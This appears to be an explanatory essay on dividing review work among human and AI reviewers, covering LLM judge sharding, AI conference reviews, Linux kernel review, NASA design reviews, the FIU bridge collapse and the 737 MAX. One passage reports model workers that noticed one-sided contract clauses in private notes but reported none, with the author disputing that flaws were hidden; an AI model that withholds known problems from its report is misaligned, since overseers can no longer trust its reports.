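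The size of the improvement is also hard to attribute. The novices had a tool, training and a narrow task, which Chauvin and colleagues tested together, and the referees had none of these. Nobody had asked the referees to concentrate on these nine points, and the researchers could count only what the referees chose to write down. A referee who noticed that a paper said little about harms may have left that out because they had a more serious objection. So the 20% measures how often ordinary review produces this kind of comment, which is what a journal needs to know when deciding whether to add a separate check. The study didn't test whether novices would beat experienced referees who had the same tool and instructions.

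Most of these checks also concern whether a paper includes certain information. A novice can confirm that a paper describes its randomisation, but to find many of the errors planted in the *BMJ* trial, reviewers had to judge whether the methods were sound. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using novices for a preliminary check so that senior referees can concentrate on such judgements, and say this arrangement needs its own randomised trial.

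### Dividing criteria among judge models

With judge models, experimenters can keep the reviewer and the work the same and change only how many questions the reviewer answers at once. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. Each call gave the model the whole work but asked for verdicts on only some of the criteria, so the review was divided purely by question.

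They measured agreement with experts using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which judge and expert agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, if the judge and the expert each approve half of the criteria, they will agree on 50% by chance. A kappa of 0.60 then corresponds to agreement on 80%, and 0.79 to agreement on nearly 90%.

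The main test used a research replication attempt that experts had graded against 116 criteria. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged all 116 in one call, its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.604. With one call per criterion, it was 0.789. If the experts and the model each approved half of the criteria, this would cut disagreements from about 23 to 12. Giving the single call a larger budget and telling the model to work step by step did not raise kappa (0.598).

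The total budgets in this test were not equal, although Akinwande and colleagues describe them that way. The single call allowed at most 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of output, or about 69 per criterion. Each of the 116 separate calls allowed up to 1,500 for one criterion, and each also processed the whole submission again. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra computation.

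A test of different group sizes suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, kappa on the same submission was 0.70 when one call judged everything, 0.73 with one criterion per call and 0.86 with groups of 32. Dividing the 116 criteria this way took four calls, which could write only 6,000 tokens in total at the standard limit. The single call with the larger budget could write more than that, but it reached only 0.65 in another run with this model. The groups also used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as the single-criterion calls. It isn't clear why groups did better than single criteria. Seeing related criteria together may help a model tell them apart, or the difference may be peculiar to this submission.

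The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On 13 legal tasks that lawyers had graded, dividing the criteria into groups of four raised Opus 4.8's kappa from 0.612 to 0.655, compared with 0.628 for a single call with a larger budget. Another test used 22 standard questions about the risk of bias in clinical trials. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, improved from 0.340 to 0.416 with one question per call, but the stronger models did not improve, apparently because they could handle all 22 questions in one call.

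Dividing the review did not help when the model could check each item by reading it directly. A single call reviewed 64 separate code changes without losing accuracy, and accuracy also held for simple factual claims about people's lives. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that a model can handle only a limited number of verdicts at once when they depend on understanding the whole work, and that dividing them helps only beyond that limit. Stronger models have a higher limit, so an organisation would need to reconsider the group size whenever it changed the judging model.

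They also tried another remedy, similar to an active design review, in which a single call had to fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for every criterion. On the legal tasks, this worked as well as dividing the criteria (0.614 against 0.611). On the replication attempt, Opus 4.8 with the table scored only slightly below the divided version at 16 criteria. At 116 criteria it scored far below the divided version, and also below a single call without the table (0.570 against 0.619). As with human reviewers, a demanding task can produce much of the benefit of dividing the work, but in this experiment it stopped working when the list grew long.

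Splitting the criteria among judges also made them harder to mislead when errors came from considering too many criteria at once, but it did not by itself protect them from persuasive arguments about individual criteria.

### An AI reviewer with five sets of questions

AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, divided review by question on an unusually large scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. These reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system produced them all in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

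The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages:

1. *Story*: whether the paper identifies a real gap in earlier work and supports its main claim.
2. *Presentation*: whether a researcher could follow it.
3. *Evaluations*: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate.
4. *Correctness*: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right.
5. *Significance*: how the paper compares with published work.

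The model could run code during the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web during the significance stage. It then combined the findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. Every stage received the whole paper and the results of earlier stages, so the stages were not independent reviewers, and an early mistake could influence everything that followed.

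To test the system, the researchers used another model to insert errors of the same five types into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one error each. They compared the system with a single prompt that asked GPT-5 for a review. The table gives the detection rates.

| Type of planted error | Altered papers | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
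|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Each stage was better than the others at finding its own type of error, which the experiments with roles did not show for human reviewers. The full system also used far more computation than a single prompt, so not all of its overall advantage comes from dividing the questions. The story stage offers a fairer comparison because it ran first, with no earlier findings to build on, and it still detected nearly twice as many story errors as the single prompt. For significance, the final review missed some errors that the matching stage had already found, so combining the findings removed part of the benefit of dividing the questions.

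The test probably overstates how well the system finds errors, because the planted errors came from the same five categories as the questions. It can't show how the system handles errors that the questions in the five stages don't cover. Biswas and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms, only detection. When two people checked a sample of 35 planted errors, they agreed that only 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to mention. That included only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors, so a low detection rate on those types may partly reflect reasonable decisions to ignore something minor.

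The organisers also surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 rated AI reviews and the rest rated human ones. On a five-point scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine measures. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical mistakes and make unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Taking part was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

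Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. This suggests that the AI and human reviews identified different problems, which is what an organiser wants from an additional reviewer. But only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

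The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI system judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Other complaints were that it fussed over small points, wrote too much, misread the paper or showed a shallow grasp of the field. The way the organisers divided the questions may be partly responsible. Going by the published summaries of the prompts, they told the system to look for many kinds of fault but didn't ask it to decide which mattered most.

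## Splitting the work into parts

Splitting the work into parts saves the most reading, but reviewers may miss flaws that involve more than one part. The size of that risk depends on where the organiser divides the work and whether anyone still looks at the whole.

### How a change reaches the Linux kernel

Large software projects divide review in two ways. First, programmers submit their work as many small changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) cites research in which half of all pull requests changed 20 lines or fewer, and a study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues in which reviews almost always covered very small changes. Second, each area of the code has owners who must approve any change to it. At Google, files stored alongside the code list each directory's owners, so the review software can identify them.

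The Linux kernel has a longer chain of owners. Suppose a programmer fixes a problem that stops the kernel from compiling when one optional feature is switched off. *Posting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, gives "gpio: fix build on CONFIG_GPIO_SYSFS=n" as an example title for such a fix. The first word names the subsystem, which is the code for pins that carry simple on-off signals. Below the title, the programmer explains what the patch does and why the kernel needs it, and adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

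Next, the programmer looks up who is responsible for the affected files in a list called MAINTAINERS. Most subsystem maintainers keep their own version of the kernel, known as a tree, and according to the Linux kernel documentation they want patches that fit it. The programmer emails the patch to the maintainers and the subsystem's mailing list. Reviewers reply with objections and the programmer sends a corrected version, perhaps several times. Once satisfied, a maintainer adds the patch to the subsystem's tree with a second sign-off line, and later asks Torvalds to merge the accumulated patches. Torvalds takes new features only during a merge window of about two weeks in each release cycle, but takes fixes at any time. People who run an earlier release may also get a fix if it corrects a significant bug and is already in the main version.

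At each step up this chain, people see more of the kernel but read less of it closely. The gpio maintainer may read every line of the patch, while Torvalds mostly relies on that maintainer's judgement. This process is better at catching errors within one subsystem than errors between subsystems. Reading can miss errors like the compile failure, because a programmer can write correct code and a reviewer can approve it without either of them trying it with an unrelated option switched off. Projects find many such errors by compiling and testing the combined code, but some still get through. According to an older edition of the Linux kernel documentation, for version 5, most releases went out with a handful of known regressions (things that used to work and no longer do), because a delay would let more changes pile up and cause more regressions in the next release.

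### Splitting by purpose or by location

An organiser can split a large change by purpose, so that each part does one thing, or by location, so that each part covers certain files. Kernel developers split by purpose. They put a bug fix and a speed improvement in separate patches, even when both affect the same file. They would also rename a function in a single patch if the change affected fifty files.

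Di Biase and colleagues tested whether separating changes by purpose helps reviewers. They took a version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code and prepared two changes to it. One gave an enemy new behaviour. The other moved a method (a named block of code) that was repeated for each type of enemy into a single place shared by all of them. Together the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted errors. The 28 participants, 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students, each learned the code by adding three features to the game. Half then received both changes mixed together in one pull request, and half received two separate pull requests.

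| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if separating the changes had no effect. Only the reduction in false alarms was statistically significant. The two groups did equally well on questions about what the changes were for.

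With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on detection. Reviewers of the mixed request found 1.4 errors on average. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true effect of separation could plausibly be anything from 0.8 fewer errors found per person to 0.4 more. The false-alarm result is also weaker than it looks. Judging by the published figures, six people in one group and one in the other raised a single false alarm each, and an exact test on those counts gives a *p* of about 0.08. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

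In screen recordings, reviewers of separate requests spent more effort looking up the surrounding code, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer of the mixed request wrongly complained that only one class (a unit of related code) used a certain method. Other classes in the same family used it too, and looking at them would have prevented the mistake.

Everyone in both groups read both changes, so the experiment tested how to package work for one reviewer, not what happens when two people take one request each. But it helps explain why it matters whether work is split by purpose or by location. If someone had split the Pac-Man changes by location, a reviewer with one enemy's file would have seen a working method disappear, while a reviewer with the shared file would have seen a new method appear and had no way to check that it did what all the old ones had done. Splitting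 by purpose keeps the deletion and the addition together.

### When the number of changes doubles

Required approvals are useful only if reviewers have time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

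The company roughly reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

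The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, although one would expect more errors to get through. A manager could conclude that human reviewers had been catching very little, or that the AI reviewers had fully replaced them.

Reverts are too weak a measure to support either conclusion. A missed error leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain an error, that reviewers catch 50 of them, and that one in ten of the rest later leads to a revert, for a total of five reverts. If reviewers catch only 25, the number of missed errors rises from 50 to 75, but reverts rise only from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000 changes. If overworked staff also notice fewer of the missed errors, so that one in 15 leads to a revert instead of one in ten,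 the number of reverts stays at five.

Some errors may never lead to a revert. A flaw that spans two parts may have no single faulty change to undo, because each change was correct until the other was made. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can stay unnoticed for years, and the study ended in April 2026, only months after most of the growth. He and colleagues add that a rapid rise in the number of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts, and that the changes developers gave to AI may have been the safer ones.

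The study's figures on bug fixes are less reassuring. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests as a whole. The extra fixes might have dealt with either a backlog of old bugs or new bugs that reviewers had let through. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the company's records of reported problems. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a fix within two weeks of an AI-written change, but they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

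### A contract with two correct halves

Reviewers can check every part of a document carefully and still miss a flaw that comes from how the parts combine. Suppose a software supplier signs a contract in which section 4 limits its liability to 200% of the annual fees. With fees of $1 million, the supplier expects to owe at most $2 million. Thirty pages later, section 11 makes it responsible for all losses from a data breach, without limit. If a breach costs the customer $30 million, the supplier may have to pay all of it. Both clauses are ordinary on their own, so two lawyers who each read only one of the sections could miss the problem.

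Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections in four documents: a software licence, a fund prospectus, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud-computing system. One of those in the licence was a flaw of this kind. AI models then reviewed each document in two ways. Either one copy of the model read the whole document, or five copies each read their own sections and the system combined their reviews into one report. If a document has eight sections, the five copies might have sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of sections would then go to the same copy. If a flaw is equally likely to lie between any two sections, there is an 89% chance that no copy has both.

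Each model had 160 chances to report a flaw. A judge model with the answer key decided whether the final report identified the contradiction.

| Model | One reader of the whole | Five readers of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% |
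| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% |

Fukui counts these as ten models, although Opus 4.7 appears twice. Llama 3.3 found hardly any of the flaws even with the whole document. All the others lost roughly two-thirds or more of their detection rate when the system split the document. Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning lost the least, but it also raised the most false alarms when working as five readers (9.4% on clean copies of the documents, compared with 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5). Part of its advantage may therefore come from reporting problems more readily.

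Fukui later discovered that the section assignments came from an earlier project and did not match the four documents, so workers had been told to review sections that might not exist under those names. Fukui corrected the assignments for the prospectus and the clinical specification, checked that the two halves of every flaw went to different workers, and repeated the test with Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. The single reader caught the flaw in 70 of 80 chances (87.5%), and the five workers caught it in 12 (15.0%). The 80 chances came from only eight different flaws, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be luck.

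The cause of the drop is less clear. If no worker sees both halves of a flaw, it can be detected only when the reviews are combined or if workers learn about one another's sections. The workers in the rerun detected 25% of the flaws in the clinical specification and 5% of those in the prospectus. Fukui suggests that one worker may sometimes have had both halves of a flaw in the clinical specification, but this is hard to reconcile with the check made beforehand.

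According to Fukui, the workers did not know that other workers existed. Yet in transcripts from the main experiment, they discuss their group, an absent colleague called Emma, and whether they have treated her fairly. In one run, a worker compares five sections of the software licence in its private notes and observes that they all favour the same party, but the final report identifies none of the four contradictions. Fukui concludes that the model had seen the flaws and failed to report them, but the notes don't seem to show this, since a contract can be one-sided without contradicting itself. The notes do suggest that the worker knew about more than its own share of the document, and the conversation about the group may have distracted the workers from their task. The experiment therefore does not simply compare one reader of the whole document with five isolated readers of parts.

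There are other reasons not to rely on the exact size of the loss. One author ran the experiment on four documents, and the corrected rerun included only two of them. Fukui cut every report to 8,000 characters before scoring it, which would have counted against the five workers if their combined reports were longer. Newer models have replaced those in the experiment and may handle partial information better, although no model can compare a clause with one it has never received.

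The workers also did not know that they had only part of a document, so this tested division by part under the worst conditions. A lawyer who knows that another lawyer is reviewing section 11 can write that the cap in section 4 holds only if no later section makes an exception, which gives whoever combines the reviews something specific to check.

### Putting the whole back together

An obvious remedy is to add a reviewer who reads everything. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for writing long mathematical proofs that does this. The system divides a proof into sections and records how they depend on each other. A local reviewer checks each new section together with the finished sections it relies on. When all the sections are ready, a global verifier reads the original problem and the complete proof as one argument.

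The global verifier looks for errors that local reviewers are likely to miss. For example, a section may use an earlier result without meeting its conditions, or a symbol may change meaning between sections. The sections may together leave out a case, or prove something slightly different from the original problem. When the verifier finds an error in how two sections relate, it names both to show where repairs are needed. It can reject a proof for one specific fatal error, even if other reviews found nothing wrong.

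This is a sensible design, but Lin and colleagues did not test the system without its global verifier. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system proved 54.0% of 300 research-level theorems, compared with 30.3% for the model alone. The system also explores strategies, generates many candidate proofs and revises them, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading the whole proof.

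Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in 24 research papers from eight fields and gave them to several AI review systems. In one system, called coarse, one model reads the whole paper for an overview, others each read a section, and an editing step merges their comments. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, coarse detected 20.7% of the errors, while the same model detected 31.0% by reading the whole paper once. However, coarse reports only the five to ten most important comments on each paper and may discard errors that its readers found, so this result doesn't show that adding an overview is useless.

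Another system, OpenAIReview, gives the model one passage of a paper at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. This raised the share of errors detected to 55.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the system detected 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% in a single reading of the whole paper.

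The summary helped most with errors that depend on context, as we would expect if it helps the model connect distant passages. With GPT-5.5, detection rose from 67% to 83% for false claims and from 67% to 85% for flaws in experiments, but only from 46% to 47% for local mathematical errors. The method uses more computation than a single reading and probably produces more comments, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Three of the four researchers work at the University of Chicago, where a laboratory developed OpenAIReview, so a test by another group would be useful.

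A running summary helps only if it keeps the details needed to check later pages. In the insulin pump design, a model reading page 130 could detect the double dose if the summary included the figure of 0.1 units per motor step from page 40, but not if it recorded only that page 40 specified the motor.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, avoid this problem by always showing the model the whole work. Their system, OSVerify, uses a model to look for errors in a solution to a mathematical problem, first in the complete solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, for up to seven checks. Each time, the model receives the whole solution and an instruction to concentrate on one piece. Akinwande and colleagues similarly kept the whole work in view when they divided the criteria among separate calls. OSVerify then examines each reported error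 16 times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a form of repeat reading, 16 independent judgements of the complete solution. They measured the share of invalid solutions each method could reject while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. With the model gpt-oss-120b on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, repeat reading rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 70.4%. On research-level problems, the figures were 35.9% and 58.0%.

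The practical benefit is that experts have fewer bad solutions to read. If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, *r* the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and *f* the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects, then for each valid solution that reaches them, experts read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

solutions in total. Suppose that one solution in 20 is valid and the system wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. At the Putnam rejection rates, experts would read about 13 solutions for each valid one after repeat reading, and about seven after OSVerify.

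Checking at several sizes accounts for only some of this improvement, because the baseline had no separate step for examining reported errors. To isolate the effect of size, Nie and colleagues kept that step the same and varied how finely the system divided each solution. Finer division increased the share of invalid solutions rejected, and most of the gain had come by the time the system was checking quarters of a solution. Finer division also requires more checks, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Nie and colleagues also set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used to report results, which inflates the results for both methods.

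Outside these tests, Nie and colleagues ran the system with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a major mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after corrections.

Rereading the whole work for every piece is practical for a model checking a solution of a few pages, but not for people reviewing a 200-page design. They could instead divide the work into parts and give each reviewer a pair of them. If the pump manufacturer cut its design into four parts of 50 pages, six reviewers could cover the six possible pairs. Any two pages would then be read by at least one reviewer in common, and nobody would read more than 100 pages. The reviewers would read 600 pages in total, compared with 800 for four reviewers who each read everything, and 400 for four who each read one part plus one who reads the whole.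 But reviewers often fail to compare two pages even when they have both, so each would probably also need a question that requires checking one part against the other.

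## Reviewing a design in stages

A design for a bridge or a spacecraft can take years to complete, so engineering organisations review it in stages and approve more of it each time. Later work builds on what they have approved, so nobody has to reopen old decisions at every review. However, an approved decision can become wrong when something else changes.

### NASA's sequence of reviews

NASA projects start with a review of the basic concept by an independent team. An interim directive from NASA (2024), in force until December 2025, required an independent standing review board at six later reviews. For each one, NASA recommends entry criteria (what should be ready before the review starts) and success criteria (what should be true before the project moves on). The table gives the main criteria. Its last two columns show the errors that each review can expose or miss. NASA doesn't list these,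 so they are inferred from how much of the system exists at the time.

| Review | Ready beforehand | Needed to pass | Errors it can expose | Errors it comes too early to expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Requirements for the whole system | Requirements meet the need and look achievable | Missing or impossible requirements | Any fault in the design |
| System definition | Overall architecture, with requirements allocated to its elements | Every technical requirement has an element responsible for it | Requirements that no element covers | Elements that can't do what the plan expects of them |
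| Preliminary design | Outline design, interface documents, test plans | Design should meet the requirements at acceptable risk | Unworkable concepts, mismatched interfaces on paper | Errors in detailed calculations and drawings |
| Critical design | Detailed design, list of single points of failure | Design meets the requirements with adequate margins | Calculation errors, thin margins | Manufacturing defects, behaviour that the analysis did not predict |
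| System integration | First test results for components | Results justify assembling the system | Components that fail their own tests | Faults that appear only when the whole system runs |
| Operational readiness | Results of all planned ground tests | Hardware, software, staff and procedures are ready | Faults in operation, missing procedures | Faults that appear only in conditions the tests did not reproduce |

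A project holds each review when its work is ready rather than on a fixed date. Between 30 and 90 days beforehand, the project manager, the board's chair and the director of the responsible NASA centre judge whether the project will be ready in time. If they disagree, a senior official decides.

NASA expects projects to adapt the criteria, and a project that leaves them unchanged should explain why. A project can also enter a review with unsolved problems from the previous one, provided it has a timely plan for dealing with them. This is reasonable, since a large project nearly always has something unresolved, but it means that a design can pass its critical review with known problems.

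The sequence does offer some protection against cross-part flaws, because the criteria for interfaces get stricter with each review. At the requirements review, a project only has to identify the connections between its major elements. By the preliminary design review it should have documents that define them, and by the critical design review those documents should be mature enough to build from. For the insulin pump, an interface document would state how much insulin each motor step delivers. Reviewers could then compare each part with that document instead of with every other part. With ten parts, they would make ten comparisons instead of 45, but would only catch mismatches in what the document covers.

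### When an approved assumption changes

Once reviewers' comments have been dealt with, NASA "baselines" the main documents, which means any later change needs the same formal approval as the original. Under the 2024 directive, a major upgrade enters the review sequence at an early stage, and a smaller upgrade between flights goes through whichever reviews are needed to show it is ready.

This works when someone recognises that an approved document has to change. Suppose the pump's interface document specifies 0.1 units of insulin per motor step, and both teams follow it. After the critical design review, the supplier discontinues the motor, and the mechanical engineers replace it with one that fits the same space but delivers 0.05 units per step. When a patient needs 4 units, the software still runs the motor for 40 steps, which now delivers only 2 units. The programmers should hear about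 the new motor if the engineers propose a change to the interface document. But if the engineers treat it as an equivalent part, the document stays the same and nobody has a reason to call a review.

Even a properly approved change can cause trouble, because reviewers can approve the new figure without checking everything that relied on the old one. For example, the alarm for an empty reservoir might also count motor steps, and someone has to remember that. Unwritten assumptions are the most likely to be missed, since no approval procedure covers them.

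Because NASA keeps a board's core members together, they should be able to notice when a design has drifted from what they approved. But they may be reluctant to question their own earlier judgement, and they are normally inactive between reviews, when many changes happen. The technical approach is also only one of six things they assess, along with strategic goals, management, cost and schedule, other resources, and how risk is handled.

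In practice, the boards don't always work as the handbook intends. Auditors at NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) checked 30 programmes and projects against nine of the main steps, and reported missing documentation and steps that staff had completed late or skipped (*NASA's Standing Review Board Practices*, 2025). Since 2015, the divisions that run NASA's missions have also controlled the boards that review them, which the auditors considered a potential conflict of interest. In a survey, nearly half of respondents said some roles, such as cost and schedule expert, were especially hard to fill. The auditors also raised concerns about pressure on members to change their scores and recommendations. In an earlier audit, the OIG found that six of the 19 board members reviewing the Orion spacecraft worked for companies with Orion contracts.

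### The Florida International University bridge

Civil engineers use a related safeguard for complex structures, in which a second firm checks the design before construction. In an effective check, the second firm builds its own model from the plans, recalculates the forces and compares the results, because someone who only reads the designer's calculations can easily follow a mistaken argument to its conclusion. Britain's standard for highway structures, CG 300, has four categories of check and requires a separate organisation to check the most complex designs. Florida also required an independent peer review for complex bridges, including a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami.

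That bridge collapsed onto a road on 15 March 2018, while under construction. Six people died and ten were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the collapse to design errors in a single connection. According to its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the outside reviewer's inadequate check contributed to the collapse.

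The bridge was a concrete truss, a frame in which straight members joined the walkway to the canopy above. Concrete trusses are very rare, and investigators found no other design like this one. At the north end of the 174-foot main span, a diagonal member and a vertical member met the walkway at a connection that engineers called node 11/12. The diagonal pushed the node towards the end of the bridge, so the node had to be strong enough not to slide.

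The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, calculated only a little over half the load that the node would have to resist, and they overestimated its strength. These errors compounded each other. With invented numbers, suppose the calculations gave a load of 100 and a strength of 110, so the connection seemed safe. If the true load were 190 and the true strength 80, the load would be nearly two and a half times the strength.

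A separate calculation of the forces at this node should have exposed the problem. But the reviewer, from the engineering firm Louis Berger, did not evaluate the nodes where the truss met the walkway and canopy, or the stages of construction. The stages mattered because in March 2018 the main span stood alone, with little concrete to hold the node in place. The finished bridge would have had a second span beyond the node, so a check of only the finished bridge would not have covered this condition.

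The reviewer told investigators that the review should have covered the nodes and stages, but that there was not enough money or time. Louis Berger had first proposed $110,000 and ten weeks, then agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks. It is hard to know how much these cuts affected the review. A reviewer explaining a fatal omission has an obvious reason to blame the budget, and even a cheap review could have given priority to the connections. Still, a 45% lower fee would normally buy a less thorough review.

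Louis Berger also lacked the state qualification required for this work. A qualified firm might have insisted on checking the nodes. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the omission, because the reviewer apparently knew they needed checking. The firm still issued letters certifying its review. A list of what it hadn't checked would have been more useful. Springer, for example, asks referees to name any part of a manuscript they could not assess.

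The bridge then showed signs of structural distress. The first appeared when builders removed the temporary supports from the main span, which they had cast beside the road, and more appeared when they moved the span into place on 10 March. By 13 March, some cracks were three to four inches deep. FIGG's engineer did not recognise how serious they were, and planned to deal with them by retightening the steel rods inside the diagonal member. This squeezed the diagonal and pushed it harder against the failing connection. No independent engineer reviewed the plan. The bridge collapsed while a crew was carrying it out, with six of the eight traffic lanes open below.

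| Step | Check that could have prevented the collapse or the deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A second calculation of the node's load and strength | FIGG got both wrong |
| Hiring the reviewer | Confirming the firm's qualification and that the fee covered the nodes and stages | FIGG hired an unqualified firm, for a reduced fee |
| Peer review | A separate model of the nodes at each stage of construction | The reviewer left out both the nodes and the stages |
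| Removing the temporary supports | Comparing the first cracks with what the design predicted | Work continued |
| After the move | Stopping work and closing the road as the cracks grew | Work continued and most lanes stayed open |
| Repair | An independent review of the plan to tighten the rods | Nobody outside the design firm checked it |

The repair plan had the weakest safeguards. It changed the forces in a structure that was already cracking, but it came after the formal design review and under pressure to act quickly. A review process that covers only the original design will miss such changes unless someone is responsible for sending them back to a reviewer.

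### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Unlike the bridge reviewer, who skipped part of the structure, the people who certified the MAX had collectively seen a good deal of information about MCAS. But they did not review it as one function, and it changed after much of the safety analysis was done.

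The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the aircraft had both a high angle to the oncoming air and a high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It also no longer needed the high acceleration, so a false angle reading could set it off in ordinary flight.

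The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and went to groups within the FAA that had little contact with one another. When the function changed, Boeing did not update the documents it had already submitted.

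*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (US Department of Transportation inspector general, 2020) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Some of the people whose decisions depended on the change were therefore still judging the earlier design. The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

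The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf, and this delegation made it harder for anyone at the agency to see the whole design. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The MAX was also an amended version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. The panel recommended judging each change by its effect on the whole aircraft. Under NASA's criteria for a preliminary design, a project should similarly assess whether any older design it reuses still suits the new purpose.

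The panel believed that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded closer scrutiny of this new use of the stabiliser if they had fully understood MCAS. This is plausible but uncertain, because the flight-test staff knew about the change and that did not lead to a wider review. Another error might have survived even a review of the complete function, because nearly everyone involved made it.

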